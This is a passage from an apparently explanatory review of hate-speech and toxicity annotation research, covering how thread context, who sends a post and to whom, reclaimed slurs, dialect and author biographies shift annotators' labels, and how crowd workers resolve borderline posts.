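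The 10% is more debatable. One tweet in that group calls a man "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers labelled it toxic on its own but not in its thread, where people were discussing a president who, they said, sexually assaults women. The reanalysis treats the second label as a mistake, but the workers may have thought the insult was fair comment. If so, they got the information they needed from the thread and disagreed with the researcher about what counts as toxic.

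If the 55% is right, context was needed for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the whole dataset. The 55% rests on the judgment of one person who had already seen the threads, which makes it hard to judge what someone without them could have worked out.

Some labels would have changed without any new information. If one worker in five would call a tweet abusive, a majority of three random workers will label it abusive about 10% of the time, and two separate rounds of labeling will disagree about it 19% of the time. Many of the wrong and arbitrary labels in the table probably arose this way. But changes due to chance should go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain a split of 81% to 19%.

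Changing the workers and the instructions also has a large effect. Workers for Founta and colleagues originally labelled 1,931 of these 8,018 tweets abusive or hateful. New workers with new instructions, who had not seen the threads, labelled 1,472 of the tweets abusive, which is 459 fewer. Adding the threads lowered the count by another 672. Menini and colleagues were therefore right to collect new labels without context rather than compare their in-context labels with the old ones.

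Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined the tone of the context for a random 250 of the tweets whose labels changed, leaving out the arbitrary cases. When a label changed from toxic to non-toxic, the context was usually neutral (69% of cases), and the swear words were often there only for emphasis. When a label changed to toxic, the most common reason was a negative context (42%), often a political argument.

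### Replies that turn out to oppose hate

A yes-or-no question can't show whether a hostile-looking reply is attacking a group or defending it. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, therefore had workers label each reply as hate, neutral or "counter-hate", their name for counter-speech. They searched Reddit for a list of hate words and collected 6,846 pairs of a reply and its parent comment, at least one of which contained such a word. One group of 375 workers read the parent first and could open the reply only after a short delay. Another 299 workers saw only the reply.

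Workers label "You're a sick person" as hate when they see only those words, but as counter-hate when they see that it answers someone who had told another user to go and watch "incest porn". "A brick is more effective" looks neutral until the reader sees the parent comment, which recommends hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

For each label that workers chose with the parent, Yu and colleagues report how the other group had labelled the same comments. With the parent, about 28% of all comments were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Combining these figures gives an approximate picture of all the comments:

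| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counter-hate without it | Neutral without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Counter-hate | 4% | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| Neutral | 5% | 4% | 40% | 49% |
| Total | 25% | 12% | 63% | 100% |

When the parent comment is shown, the share of hate rises only from 25% to 28%, but the share of counter-hate nearly doubles. Workers who saw only the reply recognised about a quarter of the counter-hate and labelled more than half of it neutral. About one in six of the comments they labelled hate was counter-hate according to workers who saw the parent comment, so a platform that acted on those labels would punish some people for objecting to hate.

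Judgments change for about 38% of comments according to the paper's table, although its abstract says "most comments". Most of the comments that workers recognised as counter-hate when they saw the parent comment had looked neutral without it, but the paper's discussion reverses this and describes counter-hate becoming neutral once the parent appears.

Even 38% is far above the 5% from Wikipedia and the news comments. One reason is that every pair in the sample contained a hate word somewhere. Another is that workers chose among three labels. With only hate and not hate, about 21% of the labels would have changed. Some of the changes also come from using two different groups of workers, as in the Wikipedia experiment.

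### Why context raises hostility in some studies and lowers it in others

Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, had the same ten students label comments with and without context. The students had long experience of labelling hate speech and worked on 10,759 YouTube comments from 100 discussions under videos about the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first round they read whole discussions. Two weeks later they labelled isolated comments in random order, and no student received a comment they had already labelled. They could label a comment acceptable, inappropriate (vulgar), offensive or violent. They judged the comments slightly more harshly with context, labelling 71.6% acceptable, compared with 74.1% without it.

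The table compares the studies that report a share for each condition.

| Study | Label | Context shown | Share without context | Share with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 250 comments | Toxic | Parent comment and title | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, two sets of 10,000 | Toxic | Parent comment and title | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Menini and colleagues | Abusive | All earlier tweets in the thread | 18.4% | 10.0% |
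| Yu and colleagues | Hate | Parent comment | About 25% | About 28% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | Inappropriate, offensive or violent | Video and whole discussion | 25.9% | 28.4% |

Some later papers misreport these results. Xenos and colleagues write that their earlier Wikipedia study also found less toxicity with context, but it found more. Ljubešić and colleagues write that both studies found more toxicity with context, which is wrong for the news comments. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, correctly report that the Wikipedia and Twitter results went in opposite directions.

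Those two results conflict less than they appear to. In the smaller Wikipedia sample, 4 of the 11 comments that looked toxic alone lost the label in context (36%), and 9 of the other 239 gained it (3.8%). On Twitter, about 59% of the abusive tweets lost the label and about 3% of the others gained it. In both samples, a post with a hostile label was much more likely to lose it than a post without one was to gain it. The Wikipedia total still rose because so few comments looked toxic alone. If 18.4% of them had, as on Twitter, the same rates would have removed the label from 6.7% of all comments and added it to 3.1%, and the study would have reported a fall. Eleven comments are too few to make the 36% a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how totals can move in opposite directions in two samples even if annotators use context in much the same way.

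The Twitter and Wikipedia data differ in other ways too. Twitter users often swear at their friends, and a thread shows that they are friends. The worst tweets had probably disappeared before Menini and colleagues collected the threads, since they could retrieve only 39% of the abusive tweets in the original dataset, compared with 55% of the rest. Wikipedia has a civility policy, so editors who want to be rude may have to do it indirectly. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise until the reader sees that the parent comment called somebody "inherently stupid".

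The starting share can't explain the YouTube result, because about a quarter of the comments there already looked unacceptable without context and the share still rose. Vulgarity made up only about 1% of the YouTube labels, so there were few comments whose swearing could seem acceptable in context. More often, annotators without context couldn't tell whom a comment was aimed at. "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Both annotators who saw the video labelled the comment violent, and both who didn't labelled it acceptable. Ljubešić and colleagues note that most of the extreme reversals they looked at depended more on the video and the general discussion than on nearby replies. A study that showed annotators only the parent comment would have missed many of these reversals.

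Showing more context doesn't consistently push labels in one direction. Menini et al. and Ljubešić et al. both showed annotators the whole discussion but got opposite results. The effect also depends on which label is being assigned. A swear word may be enough to make a tweet look abusive, and a friendly thread can cancel that impression. Hate speech needs a target group, which the thread may identify.

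### Whether annotators agree more

If missing information causes disagreement, annotators should agree more once they have it. Annotators agreed slightly more on the YouTube data when they had the context. Ljubešić and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each student and the other nine, treating the four labels as steps on a scale. The table gives the median for the ten students.

| Comments | Alpha without context | Alpha with context |
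|---|---|---|
| All | 0.582 | 0.617 |
| Comments that start a thread | 0.607 | 0.617 |
| Replies | 0.548 | 0.600 |

Eight of the ten students agreed more with the others when they had context. Agreement rose most on replies, since a reply depends on what it answers. The students labeled the comments without context second, so any benefit from practice would have made the gain from context look smaller.

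Labels for violent comments differed most sharply between the two rounds. In 62 pairs of labels, the comment was labelled violent with context and acceptable without it, while the reverse was true in only 23. Both rounds gave the label "violent" in just 52 pairs. Violent comments are rare, but platforms and courts care more about them than about the other classes, and labelling without context seems to miss a good part of them.

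Ljubešić and colleagues conclude that nobody should label hate speech without seeing the conversation around it, since in their experience labelling costs about the same with or without context. That may be true for trained students who read whole discussions in order, but it is less likely to hold for crowd workers, who in the Wikipedia study ignored the thread until the researchers cut it down to the parent comment.

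Showing context didn't always raise agreement, and higher agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate. On 123 Wikipedia texts, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. Even with the full discussion, the students in the YouTube study had a median alpha of 0.617, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreement must have come from something other than the missing conversation, probably vague rules and different values.

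### Annotators inside and outside the targeted group

The effect of context may also depend on whom a post is about and who is judging it. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected about 40,000 toxicity labels from 828 people in the United States. Each post mentions one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Each post got six ratings, three from members of the group it mentions (the ingroup) and three from people outside it (the outgroup). The annotators rated how toxic the post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

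The dataset has 6,822 items, of which 2,520 are posts on their own. The other 4,302 are posts of the same kind shown in a conversation, between an earlier comment and a follow-up. For example, "All asians love kung fu movies" appears after someone asks whether that claim is true and before someone else says how great the films are.

The ingroup and the outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Suvarna and colleagues divide these into "missed harm", where only the ingroup found the post toxic, and "amplified harm", where only the outgroup did. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. Some of the disagreement is noise, because with only three raters on each side, two trios from the same group would sometimes disagree too. Alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, depending on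 the group the posts were about.

Context tended to make seemingly harmless posts about Muslims, women and Black people look toxic, and seemingly toxic posts about the other five groups look harmless. These shifts offset each other, so the overall share of toxic items was 40% both with and without context.

Seeing the conversation didn't reliably reduce disagreement between the two sides either. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. The researchers link the increase mainly to missed harm. An innocent-looking conversation may reassure outsiders more than it reassures the people the post describes, though the study didn't test that explanation.

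These results are weak evidence of how often context matters on a real platform, because all of the text is machine-generated. The posts come from Toxigen, a dataset of statements about minorities, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the conversations. The researchers prompted it for one harmful and one benign conversation per post, so the direction of the changes depends partly on what the model produced and which versions passed the quality check. The conversations also included follow-up comments, whereas the earlier studies showed only what came before a post. Other researchers have since used language models as annotators and compared their labels with and without the parent comment, as in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026).

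### When annotators can ask for the thread

Letting annotators request context may be enough if only a minority of posts need it. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, using 10,568 sentences from the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Annotators labelled one sentence at a time but could see the whole post it came from. If that wasn't enough, they could open the thread's title and all its earlier posts. The annotation tool recorded each request.

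The annotators asked for more context for 22.7% of the sentences they labelled hate and 8.0% of those they labelled not hate, usually to work out unfamiliar slang or find out whom an offensive remark was about. Sentences labelled not hate were far more common, so they still made up about 680 of the roughly 940 sentences for which someone opened the thread.

The team gave a separate label to 168 sentences that were hateful only in combination. In one post, the writer calls something disgusting, says a woman looks as if she has "some African blood in her", and adds that this is "so wrong". An annotator could defend each sentence alone as harmless, but together they attack people of African descent.

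The annotators asked for less context as they worked through the ten batches. De Gibert and colleagues take this to mean that the annotators were learning to recognise hate speech more easily. That is plausible, since people who have read thousands of sentences from one forum will know its slang and its usual targets. When a sentence contains "they", an experienced annotator can often guess correctly who is meant. But requests would also have declined if the annotators had become tired or overconfident. The team was also still revising the guidelines during the first two batches, which may explain some of the early requests. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to take the later sentences that annotators labelled without the thread and relabel them with it.

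What the annotators learned may also not apply to other platforms. They can fairly safely assume that a vague hostile remark on Stormfront is about a racial minority, but the same assumption would lead them to wrongly flag posts as hate speech on a platform with a more varied population.

Annotators also reported needing context on Reddit. The Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 entries from 16 communities known for abuse. Its annotators saw the full preceding thread and recorded whether it was critical to their decision. According to Nouri and colleagues, it was critical for a third of the abusive entries. One such entry reads only "No u", in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult. This share can't be compared with the 5% of labels that changed on Wikipedia, because it counts only abusive entries and comes from communities where abuse is common.

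The weakness of letting annotators request the thread is that they ask only after noticing that something is missing. People who are satisfied with their reading have little reason to check it. The two students who saw the "disinfect the room" YouTube comment without its thread both labelled it acceptable.

Software might catch some of these cases. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict δ from the text of a comment alone, then used it to pick, from about two million comments, the 250 most likely to be sensitive to context. New annotators judged these with their parents, along with 250 random comments. Toxicity scores changed more for the selected comments, and annotators more often said that the parent had helped them. The researchers suggest that the wording can show that a comment depends on its parent, as in a reply that is just "NO!!". Comments whose δ reached 0.7 in either direction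 were very rare in both sets.

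## How labels change when the sender and recipient are known

Annotators can often read an entire thread without learning who the people in it are. Suppose someone posts a holiday photo and the only reply is "Put a shirt on, you old queen." The reply is probably affectionate if the two are gay friends, and probably abusive if it comes from a stranger. To tell which it is, an annotator would need to know whether the sender belongs to the group the word refers to and how well the two people know each other.

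Labels can change a great deal when annotators learn, or agree to assume, who sent a post and who received it. Finding this out is much harder for real posts, and software that searches users' profiles for it has so far helped little.

### Friends and strangers

In *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020) used following on Twitter as a rough sign of friendship. They collected replies that contained at least one of 56 swear words, slurs and sexual terms, and checked whether the sender and recipient followed each other. Three students labelled 6,774 of the replies, marking a reply as toxic if it directed harassing, threatening or offensive language at a specific person or group.

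| Who follows whom | Replies | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow each other | 2,179 | 28% |
| Only the recipient follows the sender | 1,469 | 58% |
| Only the sender follows the recipient | 1,610 | 61% |
| Neither follows the other | 1,516 | 75% |

Friends and strangers wrote different replies, so the table doesn't show how often the same words would get a different label. The students could also look up extra context, and signs of friendship may have influenced their labels. But there is some evidence that the same word means different things in the two groups. A classifier trained only on replies between strangers gave "stupid" a weight of 6.7 as a sign of toxicity, while one trained on replies between mutual followers gave it 0.4.

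Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, tested the effect of the relationship directly by keeping the words the same and varying who says them, across 49 relationships from best friend to landlord. Annotators first decided whether a person in that relationship would plausibly say the message. If so, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. They judged "You need to get out more" to be fine from a friend or a parent but not from a complete stranger. They thought "you are so dumb" was likely to be teasing between siblings or best friends, but inappropriate in many other relationships.

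Most of these messages are far milder than hate speech. Because the team looked for messages whose appropriateness depended on the relationship, the dataset can't show how common such messages are. The researchers estimate that about 19% of appropriate messages in a separate collection of conversations could seem inappropriate in another relationship.

Even with the relationship named, two of the annotators at first reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.46 on appropriateness. When they reviewed their disagreements, they found they had often understood the messages differently. They agreed on what each message meant, revised their own labels, and reached 0.92. Discussing the messages naturally increases agreement, so 0.92 is a generous figure. Still, these two seem to have shared most of their norms and disagreed mainly about meaning.

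### Reclaimed slurs

The sender's identity matters most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use with pride or affection but which are insults from almost anyone else. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to measure the difference. From tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they picked out uses of slurs that looked non-derogatory but that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank, which gave 109 templates, and then filled these with eight different slurs for LGBTQ+ people.

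Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated the sentences, with two annotators for each sentence. Each annotator rated a sentence as harmful, not harmful or uncertain, first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then supposing that the author didn't. They rated 15.5% of the sentences as harmful when they supposed the author belonged to the group, and 82.4% when they supposed the author didn't.

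The gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary posts, because the definition of harm already treats the two kinds of author differently. Nine of its eleven criteria, including "negatively stereotypes a minority", apply only to outsiders. An annotator who followed it literally would have to call the same stereotype harmful from an outsider and usually harmless from a member. The choice of tweets probably widens the gap too, because for 464 sentences, more than half of the total, both annotators thought the text clearly showed that the author belonged to the group. One template says that not all members of the group write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb", so an annotator who imagines an outsider writing it has to imagine someone pretending to be a member.

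Annotators still judged some posts by members of the targeted group harmful, especially when the post applied the slur to somebody else. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted or discussed a slur, though they were often uncertain about these cases. Annotators agreed more on posts by members (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80) than on posts by outsiders (0.60). The researchers also removed 88 sentences that one annotator had rated harmful and the other harmless, so the finished dataset understates how much the annotators disagreed.

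Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found far less agreement. IYKYK stands for "if you know, you know". They studied 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). All 21 annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they worked on, and at least five annotated each post. They saw only the text, so the researchers asked them to assume the missing context.

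The first question begins "Suppose the author is in-group" and asks what kind of reclamation is present. The options come from the philosopher Robin Jeshion:

- Pride reclamation, which turns the slur into an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer".
- Insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie among members while the word remains unacceptable as a name for the group.
- Neither.

The other questions were whether the use was derogatory, whom the slur was directed at, and in what context it appeared. Annotators chose the context from eight categories: counter-speech, quotation, discussion of the slur, discussion of identity, sexualization, sarcasm, recollection and neologism. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, once assuming a member of the group had written it and once assuming an outsider had. The table gives Krippendorff's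 alpha for each question except an optional one about a second context.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reclamation, if the author is a member | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target of the slur | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report it, if the author is a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

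Every agreement score is far below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends. All the annotators gave the same reclamation label to only 3% to 7% of the posts, and that label was nearly always "neither". When the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation into one label, full agreement rose to only 11% to 13%.

Annotators may mostly agree about n-word posts by outsiders despite the negative alpha, since alpha can be close to zero even when almost everyone wants almost every such post reported.

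Annotators disagreed partly because context was missing. In one tweet, the writer called women the b-word and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One person took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Other posts didn't fit the questions well because they used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Annotators also had different personal histories with the words. Interviewees said their views had changed with the communities they lived in, and one said of a group of posts that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

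Chance and colleagues recruited twenty-one people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and they acknowledge that this group can't represent those communities. Comparisons such as ModelCitizens show that members of a group and outsiders often judge posts differently. This is a reason to hire members, but it doesn't justify the common shortcut of treating a few members' labels as the gold label for their whole group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) had to merge the annotators' divided answers into single labels before they could use the corpus to audit language models.

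The instructions probably explain much of the difference in agreement between the two datasets. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition, while Chance and colleagues provided no training and asked what each person would want reported. The first task was closer to what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive, and the second to what they call descriptive. Annotators can agree well on how a rule applies to members of the group even if they disagree on how they feel about the posts.

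### Dialect and the author's race

Annotators can also misjudge a post because they don't know the dialect it is in. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a variety common among, but not limited to, African Americans. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in this dialect. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labeled "offensive" in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the one by Founta and colleagues (0.35).

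The correlation with the label "hateful" in the second dataset was weaker, at 0.14. It fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing either of two spellings of the n-word that Black speakers often use among themselves. So one reclaimed word accounted for most of that link, but not for the link with "abusive", which became slightly stronger without those tweets.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, also found that vocabulary mattered. They trained classifiers on the same two datasets and replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share of tweets the classifiers labeled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20% to 30%, while the dialect's grammar made little difference.

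These correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged anyone, because the tweets might really have differed in how rude they were. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw the dialect that the program had assigned to it, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five judgments per group. The workers said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are their answers for the African American English tweets:

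| Question | Added information | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Offensive to anyone? | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Offensive to anyone? | Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you? | None | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Offensive to you? | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| Offensive to you? | Likely race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

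Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to rate a post as offensive to anyone. Only the poster's likely race significantly affected whether workers found the post offensive themselves, reducing "yes" answers by about a third.

The experiment gave workers information about the sender, but the new instructions also told them that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word as an example. That advice could have changed a worker's answer regardless of what they thought of the particular tweet. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. No one established which of the tweets African American readers would have found offensive. The study shows that the added information makes annotators more lenient, but it can't show how much of the leniency is correct.

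Annotators' own attitudes also affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Maarten Sap, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. Telling such an annotator that the sender is Black might not make them more lenient.

### What user biographies add

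On a real platform, annotators aren't told the sender's identity, but many users describe themselves in a short biography. The MultiPRIDE shared task, a competition in which research teams worked on the same data, tested whether these biographies help software recognise reclaimed slurs. Its 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English all contain terms related to LGBTQ+ people (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five native speakers judged whether the terms in each post were reclaimed, and the majority vote became the gold label. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English.

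Nineteen teams took part. In one task their systems read only the post, and in the other they could also use the author's biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish. The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a class's posts that a system finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for reclaimed and not reclaimed. The last two columns count the runs that teams entered in both tasks.

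| Language | Best score from text alone | Best score with biographies | Runs that improved | Runs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.898 | 0.902 | 5 | 9 |
| Spanish | 0.778 | 0.738 | 3 | 5 |

The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Teams whose scores fell blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which add no useful information and make the system rely less on the post. Some biographies do help, such as one in which a Spanish user says that people call her a feminist, a red and a dyke. But another Spanish user, who posted about waking up "más marica" (roughly, "more of a fag") than on other days, gives only a profession and a city.

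Many posts could also be labelled correctly from their wording alone. The organisers had searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses, and some terms nearly always had the same label. In the Italian test set, "trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and five that were, while the respelled slur "forcio" appeared only in reclaimed posts. A system that had learned these words had less to gain from information about the author. The result is therefore evidence that short biographies are a poor source of information about identity, but it is only weak evidence that identity doesn't matter.

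In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) first had a language model judge from each post and biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They then trained a second model on those judgments and combined it with a hate speech model. The combination scored slightly lower than a simpler system, with 0.88 against 0.90 in Italian and 0.64 against 0.67 in Spanish, but neither difference was statistically significant. The language model had marked 430 of the 1,086 Italian posts as coming from such authors, although only 207 posts contained reclaimed terms. Tedeschini and Fasulo point out that people in the community also use these words neutrally or critically.

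### Guessing who the sender is, or asking "if"

A platform could estimate the sender's identity and show it to annotators, but the estimate would often be wrong. Many African Americans don't write in African American English, and some people who do are not African American. Dorn and colleagues say that it is sometimes impossible to tell from a short text whether its author belongs to a particular group.

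Accurate guesses may do more damage, because a database of who is probably gay or transgender could expose people who hide it for their safety. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and used their labels only to train a model. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identity altogether because it "supports surveillance infrastructure".

If a platform is more lenient towards members of a group, anyone who wants to use a slur as an insult can falsely write "proud gay man" in their biography. The platform could demand proof, but many real members would be unable or afraid to give it.

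Conditional labels let annotators judge a post without guessing whether its author belongs to the group in question. In QueerReclaimLex and IYKYK, annotators give one label assuming the author is a member and another assuming the author isn't, and the dataset keeps both. A single label instead mixes the two judgments according to how likely the annotator thinks it is that a member wrote the post. When the conversation is missing, a single label similarly mixes the judgments the annotator would make for different possible threads.

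In QueerReclaimLex, the average probability of harm is 0.155 if a member of the group wrote the sentence and 0.824 if an outsider did. For a sentence with these probabilities, an annotator who is 90% sure that a member wrote it should put the chance of harm at 0.9 × 0.155 + 0.1 × 0.824, or 0.22. An annotator who is only 10% sure should put it at 0.76. The two would probably choose opposite labels, although they agree on the chance of harm for each kind of author.

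A moderator deciding what to do with a post can't tell from conditional labels which condition holds, but can tell whether it matters. If both labels are "harmful" or both are "harmless", the platform can act without knowing anything about the sender. If they differ, the platform could leave the post up unless the recipient complains, or let the sender explain on appeal. Someone could still win an appeal by falsely claiming group membership, but the platform wouldn't need to profile everyone in advance.

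Collecting two answers per post also costs more than collecting one, and for most posts the second probably adds little, as the small test by Arhin and colleagues suggested. It makes more sense to ask the conditional questions only about posts containing words that a group is known to have reclaimed.

Even when annotators know the sender's identity, they need to know which group a question about membership refers to. Chance and colleagues interviewed a transgender person who did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed mainly by cisgender gay men. This person considered themselves an outsider to the word, although many people would use it against both groups.

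## What crowd workers say they do with borderline posts

Crowd workers rarely see the thread or learn who sent a post. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues watched nine workers label tweets and asked them to explain their choices. All nine found the task hard because they had so little context. They scanned tweets for key words, reread them, looked up slang and went back to the instructions. If they were still unsure, some fell back on a default. One preferred to label a doubtful tweet as hate speech, while others preferred not to.

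The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people called requesters post small paid tasks. All nine lived in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 tasks, and requesters had accepted over 95% of their work. In video interviews of about 45 minutes, they first described their earlier crowd work, then shared their screens and talked through their decisions on tweets sent to women in public life, such as authors, journalists and activists.

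### Looking for more information

The paper identifies the workers as P-1 to P-9. The table lists what they did, or wanted to do, about tweets they were unsure of.

| Practice | Who described it | In the worker's words |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for key words | P-1, P-4 | "a handful of keywords that jump out at you" (P-1) |
| Rereading the tweet | P-2 | "I went and reread it again to understand the full context" |
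| Looking up slang on sites such as Urban Dictionary | P-8 | "maybe I'm out of the loop" |
| Returning to the instructions | P-2, P-4 | "If I'm unsure, I revisit the criteria" (P-2) |
| Using the examples in the instructions | P-1 | "a set of examples is always helpful" |
| Taking notes on the instructions | P-8 | "my handy dandy notebook" |
| Asking the requester for more guidelines | P-4 | "the more communication, the more successful the project will be" |
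| Wanting a third category | P-3 | "I'd say hate speech" (his choice when he had only two) |

P-8, a woman in her forties, uses little social media, so she often couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar word was an insult or just new to her. Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its users, helped her find out. P-3 was unsure about a tweet that didn't bother him personally but that he thought "feels really aggressive". He would have put it in a category between the two on offer. He eventually chose "hate speech", and the finished dataset doesn't show that he had doubts.

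None of these practices shows workers the conversation a tweet came from. The instructions, the notes and the requester can clarify the rule, but usually not what the tweet means. Nobody in the paper describes searching Twitter for the original thread.

Most of the practices in the table come from one or two people, so it shows what workers may do but not how many do it. The interview setting probably also made workers more careful than usual, because a researcher was watching with the camera on and they received $15 however few tweets they labelled. In the experiment that accompanied the interviews, 109 other workers spent an average of about 14 seconds on each tweet, which leaves time for occasional lookups but not routine ones. A worker who took a minute to look up slang for one tweet in fifteen would have had about 11 seconds for each of the others.

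Later interviews with annotators support the complaint about missing knowledge. For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired a small team for ten weeks to label news comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. Afterwards, one annotator said some comments were hard to understand because they didn't know much about Canadian politics or Catholic teachings. Another said their Asian-American background helped with texts about Hawaii or Japan.

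Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, this team had a weekly meeting where they could discuss difficult comments. One annotator said that hearing how colleagues approached the work helped with comments "that were more difficult to label". The team's Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.25 higher than in earlier crowdsourced data on similar qualities. The meetings may have contributed, but the team also had longer training and refined definitions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the meetings.

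*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a survey in which about 150 Mechanical Turk workers said what would have helped them with confusing questions. Half wanted more context, 69% wanted to know the purpose of the question, and 35% wanted to know which platform would use the labels. One reason may be that knowing the purpose helps a worker judge which mistake is worse. For example, a worker might flag a doubtful post if a moderator will review it, but not if the platform will delete it automatically. One respondent also complained that requesters provide too few examples or "only provide super basic, obvious examples", which are little help with a borderline post.

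### Defaults when the doubt remains

P-6, a man in his sixties, said that if a tweet might make somebody uncomfortable, "you err on the side of caution", which for him meant labelling it hate speech.

Other workers leaned towards leniency. P-8 wanted to allow some leeway because "not everything is meant to be offensive, even if it accidentally is". P-3 called himself "a pretty free speech type of person" and thought people should be able to say almost anything that isn't threatening. P-4 also favoured free speech, and said she had learned from earlier tasks to expect true hate speech to contain "implicit or explicit calls to violence". P-9 called the category of hate speech itself "too ambiguous" and "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship".

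The threshold derived earlier is lower for P-6 than for P-8, so P-6 will flag a tweet at a lower probability of hate. A majority vote on a borderline tweet can therefore depend on which workers pick up the task.

Hettiachchi and colleagues write that workers guided by their values were most likely to err on the side of caution. Their quotations don't really support this, since only P-6 describes doing so, and the workers who defended free speech were also guided by values. Nine interviews are too few to establish which default is more common. A worker's stated default also doesn't always predict the label. P-3 talked about free speech but chose "hate speech" for the tweet he found borderline.

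Trained annotators also have defaults. Bell and colleagues report that the annotators in the speech clip project leaned towards "toxic" on a clip that had left them conflicted.

Written criteria can also give annotators a default. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators of toxic tweets rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The two working without criteria gave 2 and 3, and one of them mentioned having trouble understanding African American English. The two working with criteria, after five hours of training, gave 4.5 and 4. One of these explained that it didn't matter how a phrase was used, because it counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way. That rule removes the annotator's doubt by making the sender's meaning irrelevant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that criteria raise annotators' confidence than that they improve accuracy.

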